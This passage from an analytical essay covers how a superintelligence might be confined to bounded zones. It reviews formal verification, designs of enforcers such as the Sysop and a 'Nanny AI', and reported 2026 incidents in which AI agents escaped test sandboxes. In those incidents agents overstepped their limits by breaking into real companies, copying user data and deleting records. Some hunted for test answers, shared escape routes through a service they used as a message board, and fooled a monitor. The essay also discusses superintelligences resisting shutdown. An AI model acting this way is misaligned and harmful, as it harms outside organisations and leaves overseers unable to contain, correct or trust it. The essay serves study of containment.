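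Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification as limited to "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs," such as train scheduling. This was already hard to reconcile with seL4, and proofs now take much less work because of AI. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, whereas verifying seL4 took 20 person-years.

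The comparison makes the newer project look stronger than it is, because its proofs establish much less about each program. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs, each of which feeds data into one of the libraries. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. Still, testing could not have shown this, because there are roughly 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs.

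Work on the messaging app Signal came closer to what a boundary needs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove secrecy and authentication properties of Signal's main software library, down to its machine code. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines.

Nobody has to read those lines or trust the AI that wrote them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that the proof checker rejects any invalid proof, however it was produced. People in a lower zone could therefore accept a superintelligence's proof that their border software works, as long as they understood exactly what it proved and the checker had no flaw the superintelligence could exploit.

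### What the proof leaves out

It is difficult to understand exactly what a proof establishes. The seL4 project warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean." *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes researchers asking an AI system to formalize the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The system's version required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. In the same way, someone could prove that every visitor with a valid pass obeys the zone's limits by defining "valid" so that no pass ever qualifies.

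People therefore have to check the definitions, which can be long. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, three times the length of seL4's C code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that were proved. For a zone, the property that still needs a definition is harmlessness. The impossibility theorem only needs an operation labeled HarmHumans(), but nobody has a formal definition of harm that would cover a misleading medical opinion or a bad plan for a power station.

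A proof about software also assumes that the hardware works correctly, because it reasons from a description of the chip. *What the Proofs Assume* lists this among the assumptions of the seL4 proofs, which leave out about 1,200 lines of code that start the system. A cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory voids the guarantee. An attacker can also void it with Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows it has no access to. The confidentiality proof excludes covert channels that depend on timing.

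Unverified software that the proved code relies on causes similar trouble. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. In 105 million runs, the test found no memory errors in the verified program, but it found one in the runtime, the supporting code the program runs on, which the proof had not covered.

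Even a flawless kernel may not contain an AI if the system is configured wrongly. An seL4 system starts with a list of which programs may use which memory, and the kernel enforces that list even if the list is wrong. If an administrator gives a confined AI and a networked program the same block of memory, the AI can send messages through it without breaking any rule. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that building on a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified, because the system's design, starting configuration and trusted components must also be right. Misconfigured test environments have already let AI models reach the internet.

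The proofs also do not cover the system's users, who can still act on a superintelligence's bad advice. If the superintelligence persuaded an administrator to change the settings, the kernel would enforce the new settings just as strictly.

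## Who could enforce the boundary?

Verified software enforces whatever settings its administrators choose, so someone still has to choose them, watch for attempts to get around them, and respond. That enforcer may be stronger than the strongest mind it has to hold back, about equal to it, or weaker, and each possibility has its own problem:

- A *stronger* enforcer can hold anyone to the boundary, but nobody can hold the enforcer to it. The safety of everyone in the lower zone depends on its alignment.
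- An *equal* enforcer can resist a breach only by fighting, perhaps to a standstill, and it may prefer to collude.
- A *weaker* enforcer would lose an open contest, so it needs a structural advantage, such as control of the electricity, the chips or the exits.

Treating strength as a single quantity is a simplification, because an enforcer might be good at detecting breaches but bad at stopping them. A structural advantage makes a generally weaker party stronger in one respect.

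### An operating system for matter

Yudkowsky (2001) gives the most detailed description of a stronger enforcer in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length plan for building a benevolent AI. He calls this enforcer the Sysop, short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer. In the Sysop Scenario, a superintelligence controls the use of matter much as an operating system controls the use of a computer's memory, first in the Solar System and later throughout human space.

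Yudkowsky argued that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome. People who disliked interference might hardly notice the system. They could do anything they liked with the matter they controlled, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. He admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy.

Yudkowsky arrived at the scenario by criticizing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in communities called polises, a few biological people remain on Earth, and everyone is at peace. He thought this peace needed an explanation, whether or not attack is easier than defense at the limits of technology.

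Suppose attack is easier. If each new superintelligence becomes the operating system of its own polis, most may be good, and some may be cruel but keep to themselves. Eventually one will be an aggressor, and it will consume everyone who isn't behind an existing superintelligence's defenses. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new superintelligence has the same independent probability p of being an aggressor, the chance that at least one of n is an aggressor is

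1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 superintelligences and more than 99% after 500.

If defense is easier than attack, nobody can conquer a peaceful polis, but outsiders also can't rescue the inhabitants of a cruel one. A ruling class could create and torture trillions of minds in what Yudkowsky called a "hell polis."

The card argument assumes that p does not fall quickly. If p started at 1% and halved with each new superintelligence, the chance that an aggressor ever appeared would be just under 2%. Early superintelligences might make p fall this way by vetting later ones, but they would have to control what everyone builds, which is most of a Sysop's job. The hell-polis argument doesn't depend on p, but it justifies much more than guarding a border, because it calls for supervising everyone, including people who threaten nobody outside their own polis.

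Yudkowsky's scenario may also include a zone, "Old Earth". Everyone alive would choose between staying there as a biological human and uploading, which would come with a six-billionth of the Solar System. He thought it fair to leave Earth to those who stayed if their share of humanity at least matched Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Earth has about three millionths of that mass, so 18,000 people out of six billion would be enough.

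Yudkowsky still expected the Sysop to keep a presence on Old Earth, unobtrusive if possible, to stop anyone from launching a hell polis, absorbing the other residents or creating an AI on a home computer to torment it. This might satisfy residents who only want to be safe, but those who want a world without superintelligences would still be monitored by one.

### What if the enforcer goes wrong?

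The scenario has no outside check on the Sysop. Yudkowsky thought it prudent to assume that people cannot constrain advanced AIs by force. He also thought a benevolent AI could safely acquire as much power as possible, provided that power corrupts only humans, who abuse it for evolutionary reasons that need not apply to a designed mind. But power is useful for almost any goal, as Cohen and colleagues assumed when they designed BoMAI, and this is true of designed minds as well as evolved ones.

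The AI, not its programmers, would decide whether to have a Sysop, based on its values and on facts that may still be unknown. If it concluded that no single entity can be trusted with so much power, it would favor many independent civilizations instead. The people who depended on the boundary could not choose who enforced it or whether anyone did.

In March 2001, Jim Fehlinger asked on a mailing list what would happen if the Sysop changed in some unforeseen way over an eternity, started "to get a little dotty" and needed correcting. He also asked whether people could leave it behind by splitting off a universe of their own, alone or with a friend, and whether all its clients could agree to abandon it.

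Yudkowsky replied that nobody would program the AI to be a Sysop. A benevolent superintelligence would take the role because it judged this best, and would give it up if that changed. He thought it would take a catastrophe to change this, like the one in another of Egan's novels, where simulated creatures discover a physics that leaves no room for their creators' world. People could then leave in a "lifeboat" without a Sysop, which might let torture return to the universe but would avoid extinction.

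Yudkowsky explained what a sound Sysop would do if circumstances changed, but Fehlinger was worried about a Sysop whose judgment had failed. Such a Sysop could not be relied on to notice that it should resign. Yudkowsky also left open whether anyone could leave in ordinary times. His argument about hell polises suggests they could not, since people who escaped the Sysop could build such a polis.

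### Could the operating system be simpler than a mind?

Twelve years later, in mid-2013, Yudkowsky suggested that the enforcer might not have to be a powerful agent. He was taking part in a forum discussion, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, about whether a benevolent AI would have to guard humanity forever. One participant, Benja, hoped it would be needed only until people could manage such risks themselves. Another replied that even if 99.9999999% of people learned to get along, seven of those then alive would not, and each would probably have the power to start a hostile superintelligence.

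Yudkowsky thought Benja's hope reasonable, because "a secure operating system for governed matter" need not be "a powerful optimization process." It could enforce rules without being an agent that searches for ways to achieve ambitious goals. A participant asked how such a system could stop people from running private hell simulations, since it would have to decide what counts as one and find every one despite superintelligent efforts to disguise them. Yudkowsky conceded that the system would need to be intelligent enough to detect certain kinds of simulation, or the intention to build them, however well hidden.

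The intelligence an enforcer needs depends on the rule it enforces. The seL4 kernel can stop a program from reading forbidden memory without knowing what the program is for. To forbid torture, an enforcer has to interpret what a computation is doing. No detector could do that perfectly for every program, for the same reason that no perfect harm-checker exists, and a cautious detector would reject many harmless programs.

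Yudkowsky also suggested verifying agents instead of supervising them. If someone could check an agent's goals and its competence at modifying itself, it might be safe to let "zillions" of such agents run at root level, meaning without restrictions, depending on how often verified agents failed. To keep the chance of any failure among a trillion independent agents below 1%, each agent's chance of failing would have to be below about 1 in 100 trillion.

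Another participant pointed out that each of these agents would become the benevolent AI for its own resources. It would have to judge any mind it simulated, and any agent nearly as complex as a human would need a full "conscience" to do so. The scheme removes the single ruler, but every powerful mind would have to be aligned.

### A guardian with limited powers

The Sysop is one kind of singleton. A world government or a dictatorship could be another, if it could defeat any threat to its supremacy.

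In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a weaker guardian, which he called a "Nanny AI." It would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would control a worldwide surveillance system and a large force of robots. Its job would be to delay more dangerous technology while humanity worked out how to handle it. Its built-in goals would discourage it from rapidly increasing its own intelligence and require it to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

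The Nanny AI might keep a world free of superintelligence if it were built first, but it could not guard a boundary with superintelligences already on the other side, because it would be weaker than they are. The deadline for replacing it also postpones the alignment problem, since its successor would be more intelligent and at least as powerful.

A constitution might limit the guardian's job instead of its intelligence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent system with authority over one domain, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers. They can suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and must renew its authority at regular intervals. Policing a zone's boundary would be such a job. Rost assumes the system at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds would remain even if its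 makers had largely solved alignment.

Rost applies six tests from political theory and AI safety:

| Test | What it requires | Problem with a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Its reasoning may be beyond human understanding |
| Accountability | It must explain itself and face penalties | Overseers can't judge its explanations or be sure that penalties will work |
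| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | It could resist if it chose to |
| Non-domination | People can contest its power to interfere with them | They cannot contest it effectively, even if it never abuses that power |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower institutions cannot | It does almost everything better, so its job tends to grow |
| Resilience | Society can cope if it fails | Everything depends on one system |

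Rost thinks technical progress might solve the problems of accountability and corrigibility. The other four are structural, because they persist however the system is built. Better institutions might help with subsidiarity and resilience, but he thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory.

For a zone, the most worrying of these problems is that the guardian's job can grow. Rost describes three ways this can happen. Legislatures that see the system perform well may vote democratically to give it more work. In an epidemic or a war, it may act beyond its authority and win approval afterward because the action succeeded. The limits of the job are also vague, so a guardian that looks for dangerous imported plans, for example, has a reason to read people's mail. In any of these ways, a superintelligence could end up running the lower zone without anyone crossing the boundary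 illegally.

The Roman dictatorship is an example of a strong enforcer giving up power. In an emergency the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost attributes the institution's success to conditions that might not hold for a superintelligence. A dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and faced consequences if he didn't.

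Rost sees only three straightforward ways to make a superintelligence accept shutdown. It might value being correctable, but that requires solving alignment. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system so capable. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it wouldn't be the superintelligence he set out to consider. He also allows that it might decide to accept control because human trust helps it govern, though this may just be a form of alignment.

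When one check on a human institution fails, others can compensate. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. Rost argues that under a superintelligent authority, explanation, questioning and punishment fail together because they all depend on overseers who can no longer judge the authority's performance.

One objection is that these standards assume comparable minds, so a superintelligence was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results, which shows that the tests are not rigged. But a test can distinguish between human institutions and still be impossible for any superintelligence to pass. People who care mainly about safety might also accept decisions they don't understand. They would still need a reliable way to remove a guardian that had gone wrong, which the objection doesn't provide.

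### Equals that watch one another

Rost suggests that any workable scheme would need several AI systems that check one another. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced technology, had already argued for this kind of decentralization in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They compare three ways to monitor dangerous work. They argue that top-down surveillance tends to lead to abuse, and that letting citizens watch the authorities in return could restrain abuse but would destroy privacy. They prefer a decentralized network of automatic monitors that reveals information to people only when it detects something on a list agreed in advance.

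Thinthread, an early system at the US National Security Agency, worked somewhat like this. It encrypted data about individuals and decrypted it only if a judge found probable cause to link the target to a serious crime. But a monitor's owner can remove the privacy rules built into it. The agency canceled Thinthread just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections.

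Peterson and colleagues therefore want a system with no single owner. Its monitors would watch one another as well as everyone else, and would immediately act against any monitor that malfunctioned. The design would be open to inspection, and all the parties would switch it on at the same moment, so that nobody would have to trust a single institution. They were thinking mainly of advanced nanotechnology. Engineers can simulate such machines before anyone can build them, which leaves time to design a shared defense.

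That preparation time is also dangerous, because whichever side can build the machines first may attack instead of waiting for the others. Even if nobody wants a war, fear that someone else will strike first gives everyone a reason to attack. Peterson and colleagues write, "We see no simple answer to this challenge."

Peterson and colleagues recommend a similar balance among advanced AIs. Many parties would deploy AIs with different aims, none strong enough to dominate, and most would do best by cooperating. They argue that if people could give a single AI the right goal, they could use the same skill to set up checks and balances instead. But controlling the first AI would not give its makers control over everyone else's, which is the problem in Yudkowsky's card argument.

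Peterson and colleagues also point out that companies and states are already superintelligences of a sort, and that civilization has largely survived them. This is weak evidence about machines, because companies and states are made up of people, who limit how fast these organizations can act and can refuse to cooperate.

Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) uses a fable to illustrate the danger of spreading power widely. Physicists discover a nuclear weapon that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T engine, though a mistake in building it usually destroys a hemisphere. The world's elites, pleased that no country can monopolize it, send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are gone. The fable assumes that one careless or hostile person can destroy everyone and that no defense exists. Peterson and colleagues' plan might work if the monitors could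 stop such a person in time, but fails if attacks are too fast or too easy to hide.

A standstill between equals would suit the lower zone, because the boundary would stay where it was. Yudkowsky's 1998 list described a similar standoff, in which rival superintelligences blocked one another's plans for Earth. But if the rivals fight, they may destroy what the boundary protects. They may also prefer to bargain. An intruder can offer the enforcer a share of the zone's land and energy, while the residents have little to offer that the two superintelligences couldn't take. An equal enforcer therefore has to care about the residents, or about keeping its word to them.

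Unlike a lone Sysop, a group of enforcers can still work if some of its members are untrustworthy. Suppose nine monitors decide by majority vote, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least five are corrupt is about 1 in 1,100. If all nine are copies of one model, they share any hidden flaw, and the chance rises to 1 in 10. The risk with real monitors would fall somewhere in between, depending on how differently their makers built them and whether they could communicate secretly. The group would also hold what Peterson and colleagues call "an effective monopoly of force," so nobody outside it could stop a majority that colluded.

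### When the enforcer is weaker

People are the obvious candidates for a weaker enforcer, and a simple automatic trigger could help them. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky suggested counting the improvements that an AI makes to itself. An AI that normally makes 1,000 a day would stop improving itself after 50,000 unless its programmers approved, and at 51,000 the system would save the AI's state and shut it down. The counter would work without analysing the improvements. He considered it a makeshift safeguard for primitive systems, because a more advanced AI might mistake the counter for a bug and remove it, or object to being stopped. He wrote that beyond a certain point, "safeguards must be cooperative."

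Control of electricity gives people more leverage, at least while the superintelligence cannot generate its own. An off switch is a poor way to use that leverage, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, like the prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment, has the equivalent of more than eleven days to think in the second a guard takes to press it. A supply that runs out unless people renew it is safer, because the machine gains nothing by delaying the guards and has to persuade them to act. But it can persuade them by being useful, and people in a town that relies on it for medicine and power may feel unable to refuse.

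Chips offer an earlier point of control. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky describes fiction he wrote about a world that stopped progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at a single hidden base. He adds that Earth "was never going to go down that route." Governments could try a milder version by restricting advanced AI to licensed sites. Control of chips, like control of electricity, works only until the superintelligence can build its own supply, so the enforcer must also prevent that.

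A few exits are easier to guard than many. Inspectors could check every ship at a spaceport, or every cable into a building, much more easily than every conversation on a planet. The inspectors also need secure computers. Peterson and colleagues note that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that a multitrillion-dollar software industry was built on insecure foundations. They propose developing secure systems alongside the old ones until they can replace them, much as personal computers displaced mainframes. An enforcer weaker than a superintelligence would have to finish that work before facing one.

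A participant in the 2013 forum discussion feared that people would put off such preparations. Rewards, trade and law may control AIs of roughly human ability but not superhuman ones. Early success with these methods could reassure governments, which would then deploy more capable AIs and spend less on finding methods that still work at higher levels of ability.

### When checking is easier than evading

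An enforcer can sometimes be less clever than the minds it checks. If a rule limits something that a violator needs and cannot easily hide, a simple inspection may be enough. Peterson and colleagues contrast work on nuclear and biological weapons. Nuclear work needs large facilities, and even satellites can provide useful evidence of it. Biological work may need only a small laboratory, a few people and equipment that many others use legitimately. Peterson and colleagues expect that monitoring it effectively would require something close to a pervasive surveillance state. The size of the illegal drug trade suggests that present surveillance falls well short of that.

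By this standard, a zone could enforce a ban on 100-megawatt data centers more easily than a limit of eight chips per visitor, and could enforce either rule more easily than a ban on superintelligence. A data center that size needs power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to disguise, while eight chips need little of either. To enforce a ban on superintelligence, inspectors would have to judge what a machine could do, and the machine might hide its ability. A rule against dangerous advice would be even harder to enforce, because inspectors might have to understand the advice better than the people who receive it.

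The enforcer can also require the visitor to prove that its program never sends data across the boundary. Finding a hidden flaw in a program may take more intelligence than hiding one, but a proof checker can confirm the visitor's proof. As with border software, this works only for properties that people can define exactly, such as a limit on memory.

Repeating an inspection helps if each attempt has an independent chance of success. If each inspection has a 5% chance of catching a violation, a hundred inspections would all miss it only 0.6% of the time. But an intruder that understands the inspection might find a way to pass it every time. Rost raises a similar concern about performance measures, which a superintelligent authority could anticipate and shape. Inspectors might do better with several unrelated methods, such as measuring heat, counting chips and searching shipments, so that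 a trick that defeats one doesn't defeat the others.

Enforcement also depends on how early inspectors find the problem. If they find an illegal data center before it trains anything, they can disconnect it with little loss, but once thousands of residents have copied a dangerous plan, disconnecting the machine that sent it won't remove the copies.

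## How have real partitions failed?

In 2026 several AI companies discovered, often weeks afterward, that their models had left test environments the companies believed were sealed. Each environment is a small digital zone where a model may attack whatever it finds, with a boundary that is supposed to protect everyone else's computers. None of the models was a superintelligence, but they could plan, so their escapes are better evidence about zones than most earlier containment failures.

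### A connection nobody knew about

Anthropic tests its Claude models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a closed network and retrieve a piece of secret information. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which models doing these exercises had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. According to its instructions, each model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environments. Neither company knew of the mistake until Anthropic reviewed old records in July.

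| Model | What it did outside | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and carried on |
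| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one unrelated company's application | Eventually accepted them and stopped |

None of these models had to defeat a barrier to get online, so even formally verified border software would not have helped. Anthropic thinks that checking every connection beforehand, or watching the logs during the exercises, could have exposed the mistake sooner. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, which left time to notice. Anthropic was able to reach two of the organizations involved in the first three incidents, and neither had detected anything before it contacted them.

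Meta and Google had similar incidents while testing their own models. CNN reported Meta's in August, and the cryptographer Matthew Green mentions Google's in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026).

### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed their instructions. By September it had changed its mind, mostly because of Mythos 5.

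Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions during the incident, one at a time and without context, and asked whether each came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results real. During the incident itself, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by written reasoning in which it clearly recognized signs of the real internet. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

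The researchers also reran the model from just before it settled on publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

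Reminders lost much of their effect within three turns. When a message restated that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since then.

Anthropic found no single cause. One possibility is that models lean toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so many training environments are simulations. The company had also removed some training designed to teach the model to accept legitimate obstacles, partly because of weak evidence that it made the model lazy. Employees found the resulting version much more usable. Anthropic now thinks removing the training was a mistake.

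This failure matters for any zone whose occupants are supposed to limit themselves, by agreement or because of their own values. A superintelligence that uses its full powers in one region and holds back in another has to know which region it is in. If holding back makes its task harder, it may conclude too readily that it doesn't have to. Vinge's zones avoid this problem because a law of nature limits a mind even if the mind doesn't know where it is.

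Later models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. The newer models also acted harmfully only after concluding, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

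### The service that had to stay connected

OpenAI had a worse failure in July 2026, through a connection its staff knew about. Its agents were supposed to reach the internet only through a shared service that fetched software packages for them. By Green's account, the agents began looking for a way out around April and found one in late May, through previously unknown flaws in that service. They also used the service as a message board to divide up the work.

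The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. They inferred that the answers might be stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke in to look for them. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), thousands of agents had escaped their test environment, and hundreds took part in the attack. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents. Some affected US and Australian government websites, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

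The package service was a weak point because the agents needed it for their work, so OpenAI could not simply cut it off. It also served both sides of the boundary, so an intruder that took it over had in effect taken over the boundary. The message board was a storage channel in Lampson's sense. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* likewise attributes the escape to weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

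Some work requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the only boundary left was its willingness to stay within its instructions.

### Ignored warnings and old flaws

OpenAI's staff had chances to stop the agents before the attack. An internal team saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Green writes that the team responded only on July 4 and 5, when the agents' traffic crashed the package service. The team then rebuilt the service without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for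 weeks. By July 19 the agents had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Neglected upkeep probably also caused one of the best-known escapes from a laboratory. In August 2007 cattle in Surrey, England, caught foot-and-mouth disease from a strain that no longer circulated in animals. Laboratories at nearby Pirbright still used it, on a site that a public research institute shared with the vaccine maker Merial. Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that live virus had probably leaked from the site's damaged drains. Heavy rain had probably helped to spread it, and construction vehicles then carried contaminated mud off the site. The agency also found that the parties had disagreed about who should maintain a key section of pipe.

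Like OpenAI's package service, the drains were shared, and the work could not go on without them. The disease reached eight farms. The government lifted its restrictions in early September, then found another infected farm a few days later.

People can also carry something across a boundary that no network connection crosses. In 2008, malicious software entered classified US military networks that were separate from the internet. The official account, *Defending a New Domain* (2010) by then deputy defense secretary William Lynn, traces the infection to a flash drive that somebody had inserted into a military laptop in the Middle East. The military then banned such drives, but people on an isolated network still need some way to bring in files. People can also breach a boundary out of curiosity rather than carelessness, as the researchers in Vinge's novel do when they travel to the sealed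 archive and open it.

Containing a superintelligence would be harder than these older cases suggest, because a virus does not plan. Suppose a boundary has 50 possible leaks, each open with an independent probability of 1%. A germ that reaches only one of them gets out 1% of the time. An agent that can try all 50 gets out 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, of the time. Humans planned what the software in the military case would do, but they were outside the boundary and could not adapt to what it met inside as quickly as an agent there could. OpenAI's agents kept looking for weeks and shared what they found.

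### The repair and the second escape

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and rebuilt its defenses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and redesigned its network controls so that compromising a single component would not be enough to reach the internet. The company also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alarm was false, they were expected to pause the work.

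On September 20, a month after OpenAI announced these measures, another agent got out. It was training on a search task and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. As in July, the agent got out through a supporting service. It could reach the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt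 that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the breach, but detection could not end it without a working way to stop the agent.

OpenAI again paused the training and testing of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 in offline environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets a policy that frontier training has no live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. This removes the connection rather than guarding it, which rules out any training that needs the live web.

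The company also built a central system for stopping its models, which halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Output also stops if the system breaks down, so a fault like the one in September should now end a run instead of prolonging it. But the 35 seconds begin only after the decision to intervene, and in September the alarm alone took up to 15 minutes.

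### How failures combine

Engineers who study nuclear plant accidents use fault trees to work out how several failures can combine into a disaster. A fault tree works backward from the outcome to its possible causes. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, while an OR gate joins events that are each enough on their own.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity. Near the top, an AND gate joins six conditions:

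- Such self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- Somebody builds the AI that starts the process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Preventing any one of these conditions would prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum count both physical restrictions and policing by other AIs as containment, so the failure of a zone's boundary would fall under the third condition.

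The 2026 incidents suggest a smaller tree for a boundary around a test environment:

lasting breach = open path AND a model that takes it AND (no alarm OR no stop)

There was no alarm in Anthropic's incidents, and on September 20 OpenAI had an alarm but no working stop. The response fails if either the alarm or the stop fails, so it is less reliable than either one alone. If each fails 5% of the time, independently, the response fails 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

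Barriers that must all fail before anything gets out are much more reassuring, provided they fail independently. The middle column of the table shows how often all of them fail if each fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. The right-hand column shows how often all of them fail if a tenth of each barrier's failures come from one shared cause that disables every barrier at once.

| Number of barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared cause |
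|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

With three barriers, the shared cause makes a breach a thousand times more likely. A fourth barrier adds almost no protection unless it is immune to that cause.

Anthropic found a shared cause of this kind when it tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor, which was based on a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The belief that had weakened Mythos 5's restraint would therefore also have made the monitor ineffective. Monitors that Anthropic later built to detect escapes caught these incidents reliably.

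The table may still understate the risk from a superintelligence. It treats failures as accidents, but a capable intruder that gets past one barrier can use what it gains there to attack the next. Fault trees work well for nuclear plants partly because engineers can measure how often a pump or valve fails. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities for theirs because many of the quantities were highly uncertain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety arguments like those in aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledges that each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes them harder to establish rigorously.

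### How many boundaries held?

Nobody knows how many environments have contained their models. Companies investigate and publish breaches, but they have little to report when an environment works. An environment that works also looks the same from outside as one whose model never tried to leave.

Anthropic's figures are the closest there is to a count of these failures. Its first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model might have had internet access, and found six in which the model broke into real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how often the boundary failed, because a model can reach the internet without attacking anyone. The review also missed the incident with Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and the search found no other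 case as serious.

Outside checks on OpenAI have been narrower. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the Hugging Face attack, but only from July 7 to 13, although the agents had found their way out in late May. Outsiders have continued to find traces of other activity. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

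The cases do not show that every boundary must fail. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and OpenAI's worst breach involved warnings that people could have acted on. But the record probably leaves out the intruders that matter most for a zone, which are those that hide their actions. Anthropic took about seven months to discover an incident from January, even though its models never tried to conceal what they had done.

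## Could governments confine advanced AI to licensed sites?

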